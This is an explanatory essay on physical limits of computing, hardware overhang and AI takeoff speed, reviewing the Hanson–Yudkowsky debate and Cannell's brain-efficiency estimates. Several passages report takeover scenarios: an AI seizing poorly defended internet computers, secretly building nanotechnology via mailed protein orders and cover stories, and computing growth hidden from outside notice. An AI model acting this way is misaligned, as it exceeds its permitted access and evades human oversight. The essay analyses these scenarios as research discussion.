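# How Dense Nanoscale Computers Could Be, and What That Means for the Speed of AI Takeoff

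## Compute density, energy limits and the idea of a hardware overhang

Compute density is the number of operations per second that a given volume of hardware can perform. Even the smallest switches on today's silicon chips contain many thousands of atoms. A computer whose working parts were single molecules could in principle fit far more computing into the same space and use far less electricity for each step. Writers on the future of AI disagree about what would follow. Such machines might make the arrival of superhuman AI sudden, or something else might determine the pace before anyone could build them. Most of the argument depends on orders of magnitude (factors of ten) rather than exact figures.

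### Why heat ties density to efficiency

The usual unit of computing work is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers stored in a form like scientific notation. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. Energy efficiency is the number of operations a machine performs per joule. Since a watt is one joule per second, one operation per joule equals one operation per second per watt.

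Practically all the electricity that goes into a computer comes out as heat, which gives a simple relation:

power per volume = (operations per second per volume) ÷ (operations per joule)

A cubic centimetre of hardware performing 10^18 operations per second at 10^13 operations per joule, roughly what the best current chips manage, would give off 100 kilowatts and destroy itself. At 10^16 operations per joule, the same cube would give off 100 watts, which good cooling could plausibly carry away. *Back to the Future* (Frank, 2018) explains that heat already keeps designers of flat silicon chips from fitting more operations per second into each unit of area. It may also leave them with growing amounts of "dark silicon", circuitry that cannot all be switched on at once. Making parts smaller does not solve this unless each operation also uses less energy or the heat leaves faster.

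### The Landauer limit

For one kind of step, erasing information, physics sets a minimum amount of heat. Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, worked this out in 1961, and Frank gives the reasoning in a form that needs little physics. The basic laws of nature run equally well backwards: from a complete description of a closed system now, one could in principle recover its past. Two different pasts therefore cannot lead to exactly the same present. Erasing a bit seems to break this rule, because a memory cell that held either 0 or 1 ends up holding 0 in both cases. The lost distinction has to survive somewhere, and it goes into the random motion of the surrounding atoms, as entropy. One bit corresponds to an entropy of k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin). Adding that much entropy to surroundings at temperature T means adding at least this much heat:

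E = kT ln 2

This is the Landauer limit. At 300 K, a warm room, it comes to about 2.9 × 10^-21 joules per bit.

One joule can therefore erase at most about 3.5 × 10^20 bits. Converting this to FLOP requires an assumption about how many bits a FLOP erases. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a research note that its writers call rough, uses the round number of ten, because multiplying two eight-bit numbers to get one eight-bit number erases eight bits and intermediate steps erase a few more. This limits ordinary computing to about 3 × 10^19 FLOP per joule.

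Real chips fall far short of this, and much of the waste is in the interconnect, the wiring that carries signals between a computer's parts. According to *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (2014), conventional chips lose 30 to 60% of their energy in wires and the repeaters that boost signals along them. Reliability also takes energy, since a bit that barely clears the Landauer limit would flip at random. Allowing for both, *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates that silicon chips of the present type could reach at most about 4.7 × 10^15 four-bit operations per joule. That is almost four orders of magnitude below the Landauer limit, and molecular hardware would have to make its gains within that gap or beyond the limit.

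The limit sets a minimum energy for erasing information, so it doesn't apply to reversible computing, which avoids erasure. In a reversible computer, different states of the machine always lead to different next states, and the machine clears its scratch memory by running intermediate calculations backwards. Because it pushes no information into its surroundings, it can in principle recover and reuse most of the energy in its signals. Frank knows of no argument from fundamental physics against doing this ever more efficiently, though he calls the engineering really hard. *The energy challenges of artificial superintelligence* is more sceptical, arguing that computing without dissipation may work in principle but probably not as fast as conventional processors.

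### Two reference points: a chip and a brain

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic that AI models need. NVIDIA's Rubin, one of the newest, is now in full production. NVIDIA rates a 100-megawatt site with 40,000 of these chips at 1.4 × 10^21 four-bit FLOP/s, which works out to 1.4 × 10^13 FLOP per joule for the whole site. The figure halves for eight-bit numbers and falls to 1.6 × 10^12 for sixteen-bit numbers, so comparing two machines means little without knowing the precision. These are also peak rates, and real programs often run slower because they have to wait for memory. Still, 10^13 low-precision FLOP per joule is a fair round number for late 2026. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* estimates that AI hardware improves by roughly 40% a year, a rate at which a tenfold gain takes about seven years.

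The human brain runs on 10 to 20 watts. How much computing it does is much harder to say, because neurons do not perform arithmetic on stored numbers, so the answer depends on what counts as an operation. *More than MACs* (Olin-Ammentorp, 2025) uses the simplest definition, counting each signal that crosses a synapse, the junction between two neurons, as one operation. The brain has between 10^14 and 10^15 synapses, and its neurons fire on average 0.7 times a second, which gives 7 × 10^13 to 7 × 10^14 operations per second.

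Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, estimated how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform tasks as well as a brain does, given the right software. He consulted more than thirty experts and compared several methods. One was to estimate the compute needed to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce its performance. Another was to scale up from a part that artificial systems can already imitate, such as the retina. He also used the Landauer limit to check the upper end of his estimates, since the brain's 20 watts allows fewer than 7 × 10^21 bit erasures per second at body temperature. He thought it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough, found anything from 10^13 to 10^17 plausible, and gave less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 is needed.

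Researchers have not agreed on a figure since. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) adopts Carlsmith's 10^15, while *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses 10^16 as a working figure and says the question "has no canonical answer". A range of 10^14 to 10^15 operations per second is a reasonable convention for comparing brains with chips, but it could be wrong by a factor of a hundred.

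On that convention, the brain performs between 5 × 10^12 and 10^14 operations per joule, and the Rubin's efficiency is within that range. If the correct count were 10^17 operations per second, the brain would be several hundred times more efficient than the chip.

Olin-Ammentorp also compares brains and chips by energy per word, which avoids counting operations. People speak about 200 words a minute, so a 20-watt brain uses 6 joules per word. Language models on recent accelerators use less, but only because each chip serves many users at once, which spreads out the energy needed to fetch the model from memory. The brain still has a clear lead in memory capacity. He estimates that its synapses hold 59 to 590 terabytes, while the largest accelerator in the survey he used holds 288 gigabytes, the same as a single Rubin.

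### Hardware overhang and takeoff

A hardware overhang exists when there is already enough computing power to run many advanced AI systems when the software first works. If the first human-level program needs a thousandth of the hardware its owners can get, they can immediately run a thousand copies, or fewer copies at higher speed, without building more. Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014), in *Why We Need Friendly AI*, describe how this could happen if chips keep getting cheaper for decades while the algorithms for general intelligence prove "fiendishly difficult", so that hardware is plentiful by the time someone finds them. They expected that AIs copied across this hardware could soon outnumber people. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* defines the term and also describes the opposite case, in which the software arrives while the hardware to run it is still expensive, and the first powerful systems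 stay rare.

The size of an overhang depends heavily on how much computing the program needs. One Rubin performs 3.5 × 10^16 four-bit FLOP/s, 35 times Carlsmith's central figure for a brain, and the 100-megawatt site would match 1.4 million brains in raw arithmetic. Memory limits would reduce that number considerably. An upload, a software emulation of a particular human brain, might need far more computing. According to *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025), emulating one human brain in moderate detail would take a cluster close in capability to Colossus, xAI's very large AI data centre, so a building of that kind might run only one upload.

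Denser hardware could enlarge an overhang if it were in wide use before the AI software arrived. If an AI instead designed the hardware and then moved onto it, the extra computing power would come partway through the takeoff, the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond that level.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted takeoffs by length in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). In the summary of his chapter that a reading group published as *Superintelligence 6*, a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Looser usage often drops the middle category, and calls a takeoff fast if it lasts days or months and slow if it lasts years or decades. Bostrom's model of the process is a fraction:

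rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that people or machines put into improving a system, and recalcitrance is the system's resistance to that effort. Bostrom thought hardware might have low recalcitrance, because a project can grow by orders of magnitude just by buying more of it. He concluded that a fast or moderate takeoff was likely, though he did not rule out a slow one.

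A participant in the reading group doubted that much idle hardware would be left to exploit when AI reached human level. If computing power is cheap and can stand in for good software, developers will already have bought and used plenty of it along the way. Another participant answered that a system might need some threshold of ability before it could benefit from extra resources, but conceded that the threshold would then need explaining. Epoch AI has since reported that, as of 2025, the electrical power needed to train the leading models was doubling every year, which supports the doubt because it suggests that developers are not leaving much hardware idle. But training itself creates an overhang. It takes far more computing than a single use of the finished model (a billion times more for an image classifier that Carlsmith cites), so the cluster that trained a program can usually run a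 great many copies of it once training ends.

### Molecular nanotechnology

The idea of computers with molecular parts goes back to a December 1959 lecture by the physicist Richard Feynman, "There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom". He argued that no law of physics forbids arranging matter atom by atom, and he named tiny computers among the uses. The American engineer Eric Drexler developed the idea in two books. *Engines of Creation* (1986), written for a general audience, described molecular machines that could build almost anything, including copies of themselves, and *Nanosystems* (1992) made the technical case. The proposed ability to build large, complex objects with every atom in a planned place is called molecular nanotechnology. It would use mechanosynthesis, which means holding reactive molecules in chosen positions so that they bond where the designer wants. A nanofactory is a proposed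 machine that would make products this way, including more nanofactories. Drexler also designed a computer for such a factory to make, with gates of sliding molecular rods that block one another, a design known as rod logic. Frank, who took Drexler's first course on the subject at Stanford in 1988, counts the designs among the early proposals for reversible computing, and notes that they could not be built until the manufacturing technology existed.

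### Three views, and where they part

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the best-known of those who think molecular computers would make superintelligence arrive suddenly. On this view, people with enough computing power could create a superhuman AI by brute force, through search, simulated evolution or training on a huge scale, with little understanding of how intelligence works. An existing AI could also use the same hardware to grow abruptly without new data centres.

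Jacob Cannell, who has written at length about brain efficiency, replies that physics leaves little room for this. He thinks brains are already near the practical limit for machines of their kind and that chips are approaching it.

Others accept that computers may be able to become much denser but expect this to matter late, because better software and more ordinary chips will drive AI progress first. One reason to think so comes from Forethought's estimates of effective compute, which is physical computing power multiplied by the gains from better software. Software alone could add about twelve orders of magnitude before reaching its limits, and building more chips could add about five using energy captured on Earth. Better chips could add about six without reversible computing.

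One of the four questions that divide these views is how many operations per second a cubic centimetre of hardware can perform before overheating, and whether reversible machines can run at a useful speed. If Cannell is right about these physical limits, the other questions hardly matter. Another is what raw computing power can achieve. Carlsmith warns that his figures assume the right software, "which may be very hard to create", and the brute-force scenario depends on enough computing power overcoming that difficulty.

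If ordinary chips produce superhuman AI before nanofactories exist, nanofactories cannot be what made that AI's arrival sudden, though they might still speed up what comes next. Nanoscale computers could also make a large increase in computing power harder for outsiders to notice. Such an increase now takes sites that draw 100 megawatts or more, which are hard to hide. At a million times today's efficiency, the work of a 100-megawatt site would need only 100 watts, the power of an old-fashioned light bulb.

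## The case that molecular computers would make superintelligence sudden

This view took its best-known form in late 2008, when Yudkowsky debated Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, on the blog Overcoming Bias. They disagreed about whether a single AI project could improve itself so quickly that it outgrew the rest of the world, an event Yudkowsky called "foom". *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their posts and their comments on each other's posts.

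Yudkowsky's post on nanotechnology, "Total Nano Domination", contains two forecasts. The first is an hour-by-hour story about uploads, which he used to make a point about races and said he did not believe. The second is his actual prediction, given in one sentence, that someone would "brute-force an unFriendly AI" on an extremely powerful nanocomputer and the world would end soon after. "Unfriendly" was his word for an AI whose goals leave no room for human welfare. Nearly all the reasoning is in the upload story, so a fair account of his case has to draw on both forecasts and on "Hard Takeoff", a post he wrote a few days later.

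### A factory that supplies itself

Yudkowsky began by asking why no country or company has ever turned a lead in computing into control of the world, even though people constantly use computers to design better computers. His answer was that they depend on suppliers. A firm that writes better software still buys its chips from Intel and its electricity from a utility, and it can't improve either, so most of what it relies on stays the same.

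The usual example in the debate was Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, whose team set out in the 1960s to build tools that would help it build better tools. The team demonstrated hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, then lost most of its funding and dispersed.

A nanofactory would escape this dependence because it would work with atoms, and any carbon atom is as good as another. Yudkowsky wrote that the environment would hold an unlimited supply of "perfectly machined spare parts". If the nanofactory could make solar cells, it would have its own energy. If it could also make computers and more nanofactories, its owner would need very little from anyone else. An improvement to any part of this loop would make the rest faster or cheaper, and the owner would keep the whole gain, so the gains would compound.

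Speed of production matters too. When a laboratory today demonstrates a battery that is 50% better, somebody still has to build a production line, and competitors hear the news in the meantime. Yudkowsky imagined a defence chief who hears such news and has five minutes before a rival has refitted all its weapons. When production is that fast, two equally matched countries can quickly become unequal, because whichever finds the next improvement can install it at once and use it to search for the one after. He allowed that such a world might stay stable, but thought it would need some additional force to do so.

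Self-copying machines would not by themselves guarantee victory, however, even to someone with a week's lead. Yudkowsky cited a calculation by the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas that some kinds could spread across the Earth in two days, but somebody would still have to design weapons and a government. A machine might also make 99% of itself and still need one expensive chip from outside, so the leading countries could approach full replication in small steps while still deterring one another with nuclear missiles.

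Yudkowsky was willing to believe that nanotechnology would arrive gradually and give nobody a sudden advantage, mainly because he expected design to remain hard after manufacturing became easy. He thought Drexler was too optimistic about debugging in *Nanosystems*. The real danger, he thought, would start when the designers themselves ran on the new hardware.

### The upload race

The upload story assumes that nanotechnology is mature and shared by many countries. Several teams are racing to produce uploads that can do research, and one succeeds a day before the others, whose uploads still suffer seizures and memory faults. The leading team's uploads have problems too, but they are sane enough to start fixing themselves. The hardware is powerful enough to run them at ten thousand times human speed from the start, and each hour of outside time brings another round of improvement.

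| Hour | Speed, relative to a human | Working time the uploads experience | Outcome in the story |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | about 1 year | ten times the speed, and some faults repaired |
| 2 | 100,000 | about 11 years | ten times the speed again |
| 3 | 1,000,000 | about 114 years | work begins on raising intelligence itself |

Much of the advantage exists before the uploads improve at all. Even if they never got faster, they would fit 27 years of research into the one-day lead. The later rounds are more speculative, since Yudkowsky gives no reason why a year of research should make an upload ten times faster, or why another decade should do so again. Physical experiments would also cause long delays, since at the starting speed the uploads would experience a one-hour experiment as more than a year of waiting. Mature nanotechnology would reduce these delays, because the team could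 build a new processor almost as soon as it had designed one.

The leaders could publish their methods and let everyone catch up, but they would have to trust that no partner was hiding a way to run uploads ten times faster still. Yudkowsky also described a closer race, in which one state makes its uploads think 50% faster and is the only one with this improvement for fifty minutes. For uploads running at ten thousand times human speed, that is nearly a year of thinking, long enough to find a few more improvements of the same size. He conceded that the lead would not grow much if most of each group's progress came from other groups.

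Hanson asked whether the leading team would have to manufacture more uploads within that day than everyone else combined. Yudkowsky replied that what mattered was how much nanocomputer was already available, not how much the team could produce. He guessed that a cubic metre of it, drawing a megawatt, would be plenty.

So the story works only if fast hardware exists before uploads do, as Yudkowsky said. If people develop uploads while computers are still too slow to run them quickly, the first good ones might think at a hundredth of human speed and confer no special advantage. At that speed, a one-day lead would amount to about fourteen minutes of human thought.

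### Brute force

Yudkowsky expected brute force to produce an AI and overtake all of this before anyone had learned how to give an AI safe goals. "Total Nano Domination" does not argue that enough computing power could produce one. "Hard Takeoff" gives a better idea of what he thought extra computing power could achieve, which is less than "brute force" suggests.

Yudkowsky wrote that with a poor algorithm, several orders of magnitude more computing power yield only a linear gain. He would not fear Cyc, a long-running attempt to give a computer common sense, even if it ran on a machine the size of the Moon. The search for AI therefore has to find good algorithms, as natural selection did. Biology gave him some encouragement, because hominid brains grew about fivefold in five million years and he saw no sign in the record of steeply diminishing returns. An AI might spread onto five thousand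 times as much hardware in five minutes. But he called such analogies "fraught" and thought that improvements to the brain's software had almost certainly mattered far more than its size.

His worked example starts with an AI that runs on a thousand processors and improves itself so slowly that its planned changes would take fifty years. It then takes over poorly defended computers on the internet, or finds a legal way to rent a lot of computing power. Suppose this gives it ten thousand times the hardware but makes its research only ten times faster. The planned changes would then take five years, which is still a slow takeoff by most definitions.

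The rest of the speed has to come from feedback. Every later improvement also runs on ten thousand times as much hardware, so it helps more and is more likely to lead to another. Yudkowsky compared this to a pile of uranium, where adding more uranium can turn a reaction that dies out into one that grows, even though each neutron behaves the same way. The comparison holds only if AI research has a similar threshold, which is an assumption. Yudkowsky declined to put numbers on the process because he thought no model could account for its bottlenecks and sudden jumps.

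### The premises

Molecular computers would provide the same kind of windfall as the internet in that example, possibly on a much larger scale. The full argument needs four premises:

1. There is a great deal of physical headroom. Matter can perform many orders of magnitude more operations per joule, and per cubic centimetre, than brains or chips do now. Cannell's *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* reports, and disputes, an estimate Yudkowsky gave in late 2021 that the brain is about six orders of magnitude from the thermodynamic limit. See "How much computing matter can do before heat stops it".
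2. Computing power can substitute for insight, so that people who do not understand intelligence can still produce it. See "What raw computing power buys without understanding".
3. The hardware arrives before the software that can exploit it, or else an AI that already exists can get the hardware built quickly. See "Whether such hardware can be built, and how soon".
4. The increase in computing power gives little outward sign, so nobody reacts in time. See "Whether the growth in computing power would be visible".

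Every version of the view needs the first and third of these, but some versions can do without the others. An upload race does not need the second, because copying a brain takes knowledge of scanning and neurons rather than blind search. An AI that moves onto better hardware needs only a weak form of the second, since it already has working software. The fourth affects whether anyone could intervene more than it affects the speed, and a race between governments could be sudden even if everyone could see it happening.

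### Why the order of arrival matters

Most of the literature on the third premise is about ordinary chips. *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) starts from an argument by several AI pioneers that computing power to match a human brain would be cheap within a few decades. Software to use it would probably follow within another two decades, giving human-level AI before 2060. The step from cheap hardware to software is the weak part of this argument.

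*Why early singularities are softer* (Sandberg, 2010) summarised what Sandberg and Shulman had found about that step. Better hardware had clearly helped with chess, computer vision and text processing, but software improvements often seemed to bring larger jumps. Since 1970, hardware capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, without a comparable gain in machine intelligence. Sandberg and Shulman suspected that progress depended on rare insights and on experiments that have to be done in sequence. In that case, ten thousand researchers would probably achieve less in one year than a thousand would in ten.

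If hardware is the limit, the first human-level AI will run on the largest machine its builders can afford, leaving little for extra copies, and growth will keep pace with the supply of chips. If the limit is insight, chips will keep improving while researchers wait, creating a hardware overhang. This implies that takeoff would be gentler if AI came early and sharp if it came late. Sandberg thought it was hard to make a coherent case for AI arriving late but smoothly.

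Others drew the same conclusion. *Future technology* (2011) quotes Jaan Tallinn, one of the programmers who created Skype, as arguing that the first AI would probably run on a computer several orders of magnitude faster than it needed. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon made much the same case in 2012, using the term "computing overhang".

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* adds a content overhang, meaning the stock of human writing that a fast-reading program could absorb soon after it reached human level. This argument looks weaker now than it did in 2014, because developers train language models on a large part of that writing long before the models reach human level. The book also uses "crossover" for the point beyond which a system does most of the work of improving itself. A sudden large gain in hardware would matter more after crossover, because the system could use it to improve itself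 further.

Hanson accepted the basic logic of the hardware overhang. He wrote in the debate that if scanning and cell modelling were ready well before computers were cheap, uploads would displace human workers gradually as hardware costs fell. But if one group made the last modelling breakthrough when running an upload already cost far less than a human wage, that group could gain enormous wealth. He and Yudkowsky disagreed about how likely such a lead was and what a group could do with it.

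None of these arguments requires molecular computers, because ordinary progress in chips can create an overhang if the software arrives late enough. Yudkowsky suspected in 2008 that a mind of roughly human ability could run on a desktop computer, perhaps even one from 1996, though he said there were "no real numbers behind it". If he was right, the overhang has existed for decades, and someone with the right idea would not need a nanofactory. Molecular computers would still help people who lack that idea search for it, and they would let a working AI grow much further.

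### Hanson's reply

Hanson thought this picture underrated trade. In *Dreams of Autarky*, an essay he reused in the debate, Hanson (1999) argued that futurists habitually imagine technologies far more self-sufficient than real ones. His examples included space colonies and "genie nanotech", a refrigerator-sized nanofactory that could make any consumer product from a design and a few chemical feedstocks.

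Control over atoms would provide only part of that. By his figures, manufacturing accounted for about 15% of GDP, and the physical equipment for it about 5%. Nanotechnology would directly make only the equipment cheaper. Making the rest cheap would require automating the entire process, including quality control, waste management and recovery from errors, and that would take AI "far more advanced than we presently possess". If this is right, it weakens half of the third premise, because nanofactories that depend on advanced AI cannot produce a stock of cheap nanocomputers before advanced AI exists.

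To take over the world, a small group would need something rarer still, a powerful technology that could advance without help from advances elsewhere. Hanson said the world had not yet seen one. Chip design, for instance, keeps getting harder, and progress continues because an ever richer world economy can pay for it. In the past, regions cut off from others grew more slowly.

Hanson's *Whither Manufacturing?* (2008) questioned the assumption that production would become local. In the 1970s many people expected everyone to share time on a few huge computers because big machines processed data more cheaply, but they overlooked the trouble of administering shared machines. Hanson suspected that futurists had overgeneralized from the success of the personal computer, and he saw no general law that production moves into the home. For bulk materials, output rises with a plant's volume while the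 cost of the machinery tends to rise with its surface area, which favours large plants. Transport costs and local tastes favour small ones. Manufacturers also rely on skilled workers because the manufacturers themselves often do not know how they achieve their quality.

Yudkowsky agreed that automation would increase gradually, but he expected it to go much further in nanotechnology than in ordinary factories, for the same reason it has in computer chips. Nobody could supervise each of a trillion operations, so each has to be reliable enough to run unsupervised. Designers could also keep people out of the production area entirely and work with parts whose behaviour follows closely from physical law.

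Hanson answered that an automated plant need not be self-sufficient, because different groups could automate different stages and ship parts to each other. Yudkowsky pointed out that most computers do their own calculations, even though sending data to a distant specialised machine costs almost nothing, but he admitted that this proved nothing. His example is weaker now, because the most capable AI models run in large data centres that users reach over a network.

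A better defence is his remark that a single nanofactory with a single upload living inside it would contain its own research as well as its own supply chain. Hanson's argument is strong because no small group of people includes all the specialists a modern economy needs. A million uploads or AI systems might include them, and could divide up the work inside one building. They would still have to acquire the practical knowledge that human manufacturers cannot explain, and neither man showed how long that would take.

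Elsewhere in the debate, Yudkowsky described three kinds of technological landscape. In a smooth one, nobody can take over even if everyone keeps secrets. In a somewhat steep one, a leader who keeps secrets can pull ahead of everyone, but sharing prevents this. In one with cliffs, a single discovery can let one participant take over despite earlier sharing. He thought nanotechnology probably belonged to the second kind and AI to the third. Hanson replied that a claim so far outside human experience needed a very good argument, and that he had not yet heard one. Yudkowsky's classification implies that trade could keep a world of nanofactories in balance until AI or uploads arrived.

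Hanson also observed that the less manufacturing could be done locally, the harder it would be for an AI to build what it needed in secret. Yudkowsky thought a clever enough AI could invent cover stories and could start with a few proteins ordered by mail, since ribosomes, which make proteins in living cells, are already fairly general molecular factories. Hanson said this showed how extreme an intelligence Yudkowsky was assuming, since a week-old machine would have to know how to turn some proteins into an industry stronger than the rest of the world's.

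### The argument since 2008

In that last reply the superintelligence comes first and then invents nanotechnology, which became Yudkowsky's usual order. *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* quotes the version he often used later. A superintelligence works out how proteins fold, emails DNA sequences to laboratories and mixes the products into an artificial ribosome. It uses the ribosome to build a second and then a third generation of tools, until it reaches full molecular nanotechnology. In this version the AI uses molecular machines to gain power, but they don't explain how it came to exist.

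Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), keep this order in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, part of MIRI's online supplement to the book, describes nanotechnology as one thing a smarter-than-human AI might invent, and says much of such an AI's power would likely come from advancing science and technology.

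The book also repeats the figure of ten thousand times human speed, but no longer relies on nanocomputers to reach it. Transistors switch billions of times a second, while an unusually fast neuron fires about a hundred times. The book argues that a machine on present-day hardware could think ten thousand times faster than a person, even if it needed a thousand transistor operations to do the work of one neural spike.

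That comparison covers the speed of each step but not how many steps must happen at once. On Carlsmith's central estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s for a brain, running one mind at ten thousand times human speed would take 10^19 FLOP/s. That is the peak four-bit output of nearly 300 Rubin chips, if they divided the work perfectly. A large data centre has many more chips, so the claim is at least plausible in raw arithmetic, though memory and communication between the chips could slow the mind greatly.

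The larger change is that AI developers now rely on brute force. They train systems with huge amounts of computing power and do not understand in detail how the results work, which is why Yudkowsky and Soares describe today's AI as grown rather than crafted. This is close to what Yudkowsky predicted in 2008, except that it is happening on silicon chips. It lends some support to the second premise but removes the main reason to expect that nanocomputers would have to come first. That leaves only the other half of the third premise, that an existing AI could get molecular hardware built within days or months.

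## The case that brains and chips are already near the practical limit

Yudkowsky's argument depends on brains and chips having a lot of room to improve before they reach physical limits, and Jacob Cannell thinks they have very little. Cannell is an engineer who has worked on graphics programming, machine learning and neuroscience. He published his estimates on the online forum LessWrong in 2022, and in April 2023 he used them to argue against Yudkowsky in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* and a sequel, *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*.

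Cannell thinks the brain is within roughly one order of magnitude of the best that a conventional computer of its size could do. He thinks chips are approaching a similar limit with a different design that favours speed over memory.

### Why the distance to the limit matters

If the brain is a million times less efficient than the best possible hardware, engineers whose chips had just matched it could still make them a million times more efficient. Cannell guessed that this would take about two decades at the usual pace. At the 40% a year that Epoch AI estimates for AI hardware, it would take about four decades. AI systems working on chip design might make those gains much faster, which would be a fast takeoff. If the brain is already near the limit, engineers will have used up most of the possible gains by the time they match it, and takeoff will be slower.

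This reasoning assumes that machines reach human ability at about the same time as they match the brain's energy efficiency. Several readers objected that people define human-level AI by what it can do, however much power it uses. If the first such AI used a thousand times as much power as a brain, a thousandfold improvement would remain even if nothing could be more efficient than the brain. Cannell himself expected early brain-scale AI to need about a kilowatt per mind and later hardware to bring that down to 10 watts, so he too left room for a gain after parity, though a hundredfold one rather than a millionfold one.

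The figure of a million comes from Yudkowsky's essay *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He estimated that a brain uses about 500,000 times as much energy to compute as thermodynamics requires, because a nerve cell has to pump thousands of ions back across each stretch of its membrane after every signal. He accepted that some biological machinery is superb. ATP synthase, the enzyme that makes the cell's fuel, may be close to 100% efficient, but it is more than 1.5 billion years old and every cell depends on it. He saw no reason to expect the same efficiency in something as large and recent as a human brain.

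### The least power a brain could use

Cannell tried to work out the minimum directly. He began with the energy of a single bit, for which the convenient unit is the electronvolt (eV), equal to 1.6 × 10^-19 joules. In these units the Landauer limit at room temperature is about 0.018 eV, far too little to keep a bit from flipping at random. The chance of an error is roughly

error probability = e^(−E/kT)

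where E is the energy that holds the bit in place. At 0.1 eV the bit fails about once in fifty tries, and at 1 eV about once in 6 × 10^16. Cannell therefore charged between 0.1 eV for an unreliable bit and 1 eV for a reliable one, which is more than fifty times the Landauer limit.

Cannell next estimated how much energy a synapse uses. A synapse scales an incoming signal by its own strength, which is much like multiplying two numbers. The operation is analog, so the size of the result depends on how many charged particles move. Each particle moves partly at random, so a precise result requires many of them. By Cannell's formula, β bits of precision require about 2^(2β) particles, so each extra bit quadruples the number. Eight bits require 2^16, or about 65,000, which he rounded to 10^5. At 0.1 eV per particle, one multiplication uses about 6,000 eV, or 10^-15 joules.

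By one estimate, the brain has about 2 × 10^14 synapses, each active about once every two seconds. If each event counts as one to ten simple operations, the brain performs 10^14 to 10^15 operations per second, which would need at least 0.1 to 1 watt.

Wiring adds about as much again. Cannell modelled a wire as a row of tiles about a nanometre long, roughly the wavelength of an electron at these energies, and assumed that a signal must use one bit's worth of energy in every tile. Sending a reliable bit would take about 10^-19 joules per nanometre, or 100 femtojoules per millimetre (a femtojoule is 10^-15 joules). Error correction might reduce this to 10 femtojoules per millimetre. The brain contains about a million kilometres of nerve fibre carrying around ten bits per second, so its wiring would need 0.1 to 1 watt.

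The two parts total 0.2 to 2 watts. Cannell assumed the brain uses 10 watts, which is 5 to 50 times this minimum.

He pointed to measurements that partly agree with his formula. About 10^5 ions cross the receiving cell's membrane in a typical synaptic event, close to the number the formula requires. The best experimental analog chips use 10^-14 to 10^-15 joules per operation, and they reach the lower figure only at less than four bits of precision.

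The result depends heavily on the choice of eight bits. Measurements of synapses in the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory, suggest a precision of about five bits. That would need only about a thousand particles and cut the minimum for multiplication 64-fold. Cannell defended the choice by arguing that learning needs finer adjustments than ordinary use does, and that a minority of very precise synapses would dominate the total. Both points are reasonable, but the estimate is still much less certain than its close match with the ion count suggests.

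Another doubt is whether thinking requires all this work. In the discussion under *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency* (2023), one participant found it hard to believe that a synapse could be near any limit when each signal releases about 10,000 neurotransmitter molecules, which the cell then has to collect again. Cannell replied that a synapse does far more than pass on one bit, because it also stores a weight, multiplies by it and adjusts it during learning, and that a digital circuit would need at least 10,000 transistors to do the same.

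Someone else answered that this estimate is for a faithful copy of the synapse. A mind might not need one, just as engineers can often remove many connections from an artificial network without changing its behaviour much. A comment on *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* made a similar point about units. A chip's FLOP/s rating measures how many pairs of numbers the whole machine can take in each second and return correct results for. Nobody can give a brain 10^14 pairs of numbers and get back their products. Even if every synapse did its own task perfectly, a different arrangement might produce the same intelligence with much less work.

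Cannell estimated that in 2021, graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI work) were one or two orders of magnitude from the limit for machines of their kind. He expected that shrinking their parts further would improve energy efficiency by less than a factor of ten. By his figures, a 2021 GPU performed up to 10^14 FLOP/s on about 300 watts, or 3 × 10^11 FLOP per joule. NVIDIA's Rubin achieves about five times that efficiency at sixteen-bit precision, so his forecast has held so far. At the recent pace, chips would pass ten times the 2021 figure in a little over two more years, though some of that gain may come from better design rather than smaller parts.

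Cannell thought GPUs were less efficient than brains, mostly because they keep a model's weights in separate memory chips a few centimetres from the processors. Fetching 10^15 bits over three centimetres takes about 3,000 joules by his wiring estimate, so a machine that did this a hundred times a second would draw 300 kilowatts. A synapse stores its weight where it does the multiplication, so the brain only has to move the outputs of neurons, which are far fewer than the weights. He concluded that the most efficient future hardware would also have to store weights where it uses them.

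### Could the brain be smaller or faster?

Shorter wires would save energy, so Cannell also asked how small a brain could be. At their smallest possible size, all the synapses together would fill about 10^18 cubic nanometres, and so would all the wires. A real brain occupies 10^24, a million times as much, so it is at most a hundred times wider than necessary. He thought ten times was more likely, because fast signals need thick fibres. He allowed that a machine not restricted to the brain's size might be a few orders of magnitude more efficient, rather than one order of magnitude.

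He thought heat would prevent much of this shrinking. A brain one-tenth as wide that gave off the same power would have to shed a hundred times as much heat per unit of area. He calculated that its temperature would be about 1,180 K if it cooled only by radiation. At one-hundredth of the width, it would be about 3,750 K, hotter than the filament of a light bulb.

These temperatures are misleading because brains and chips pass their heat to a fluid or a piece of metal and radiate hardly any of it. Cannell estimated that the brain gives off about 1,000 watts per square metre and a 2021 GPU nearly a million. A brain a tenth as wide would give off 100,000 watts per square metre, well below what GPU coolers already handle. A brain a hundredth as wide would exceed their capacity by a factor of about ten.

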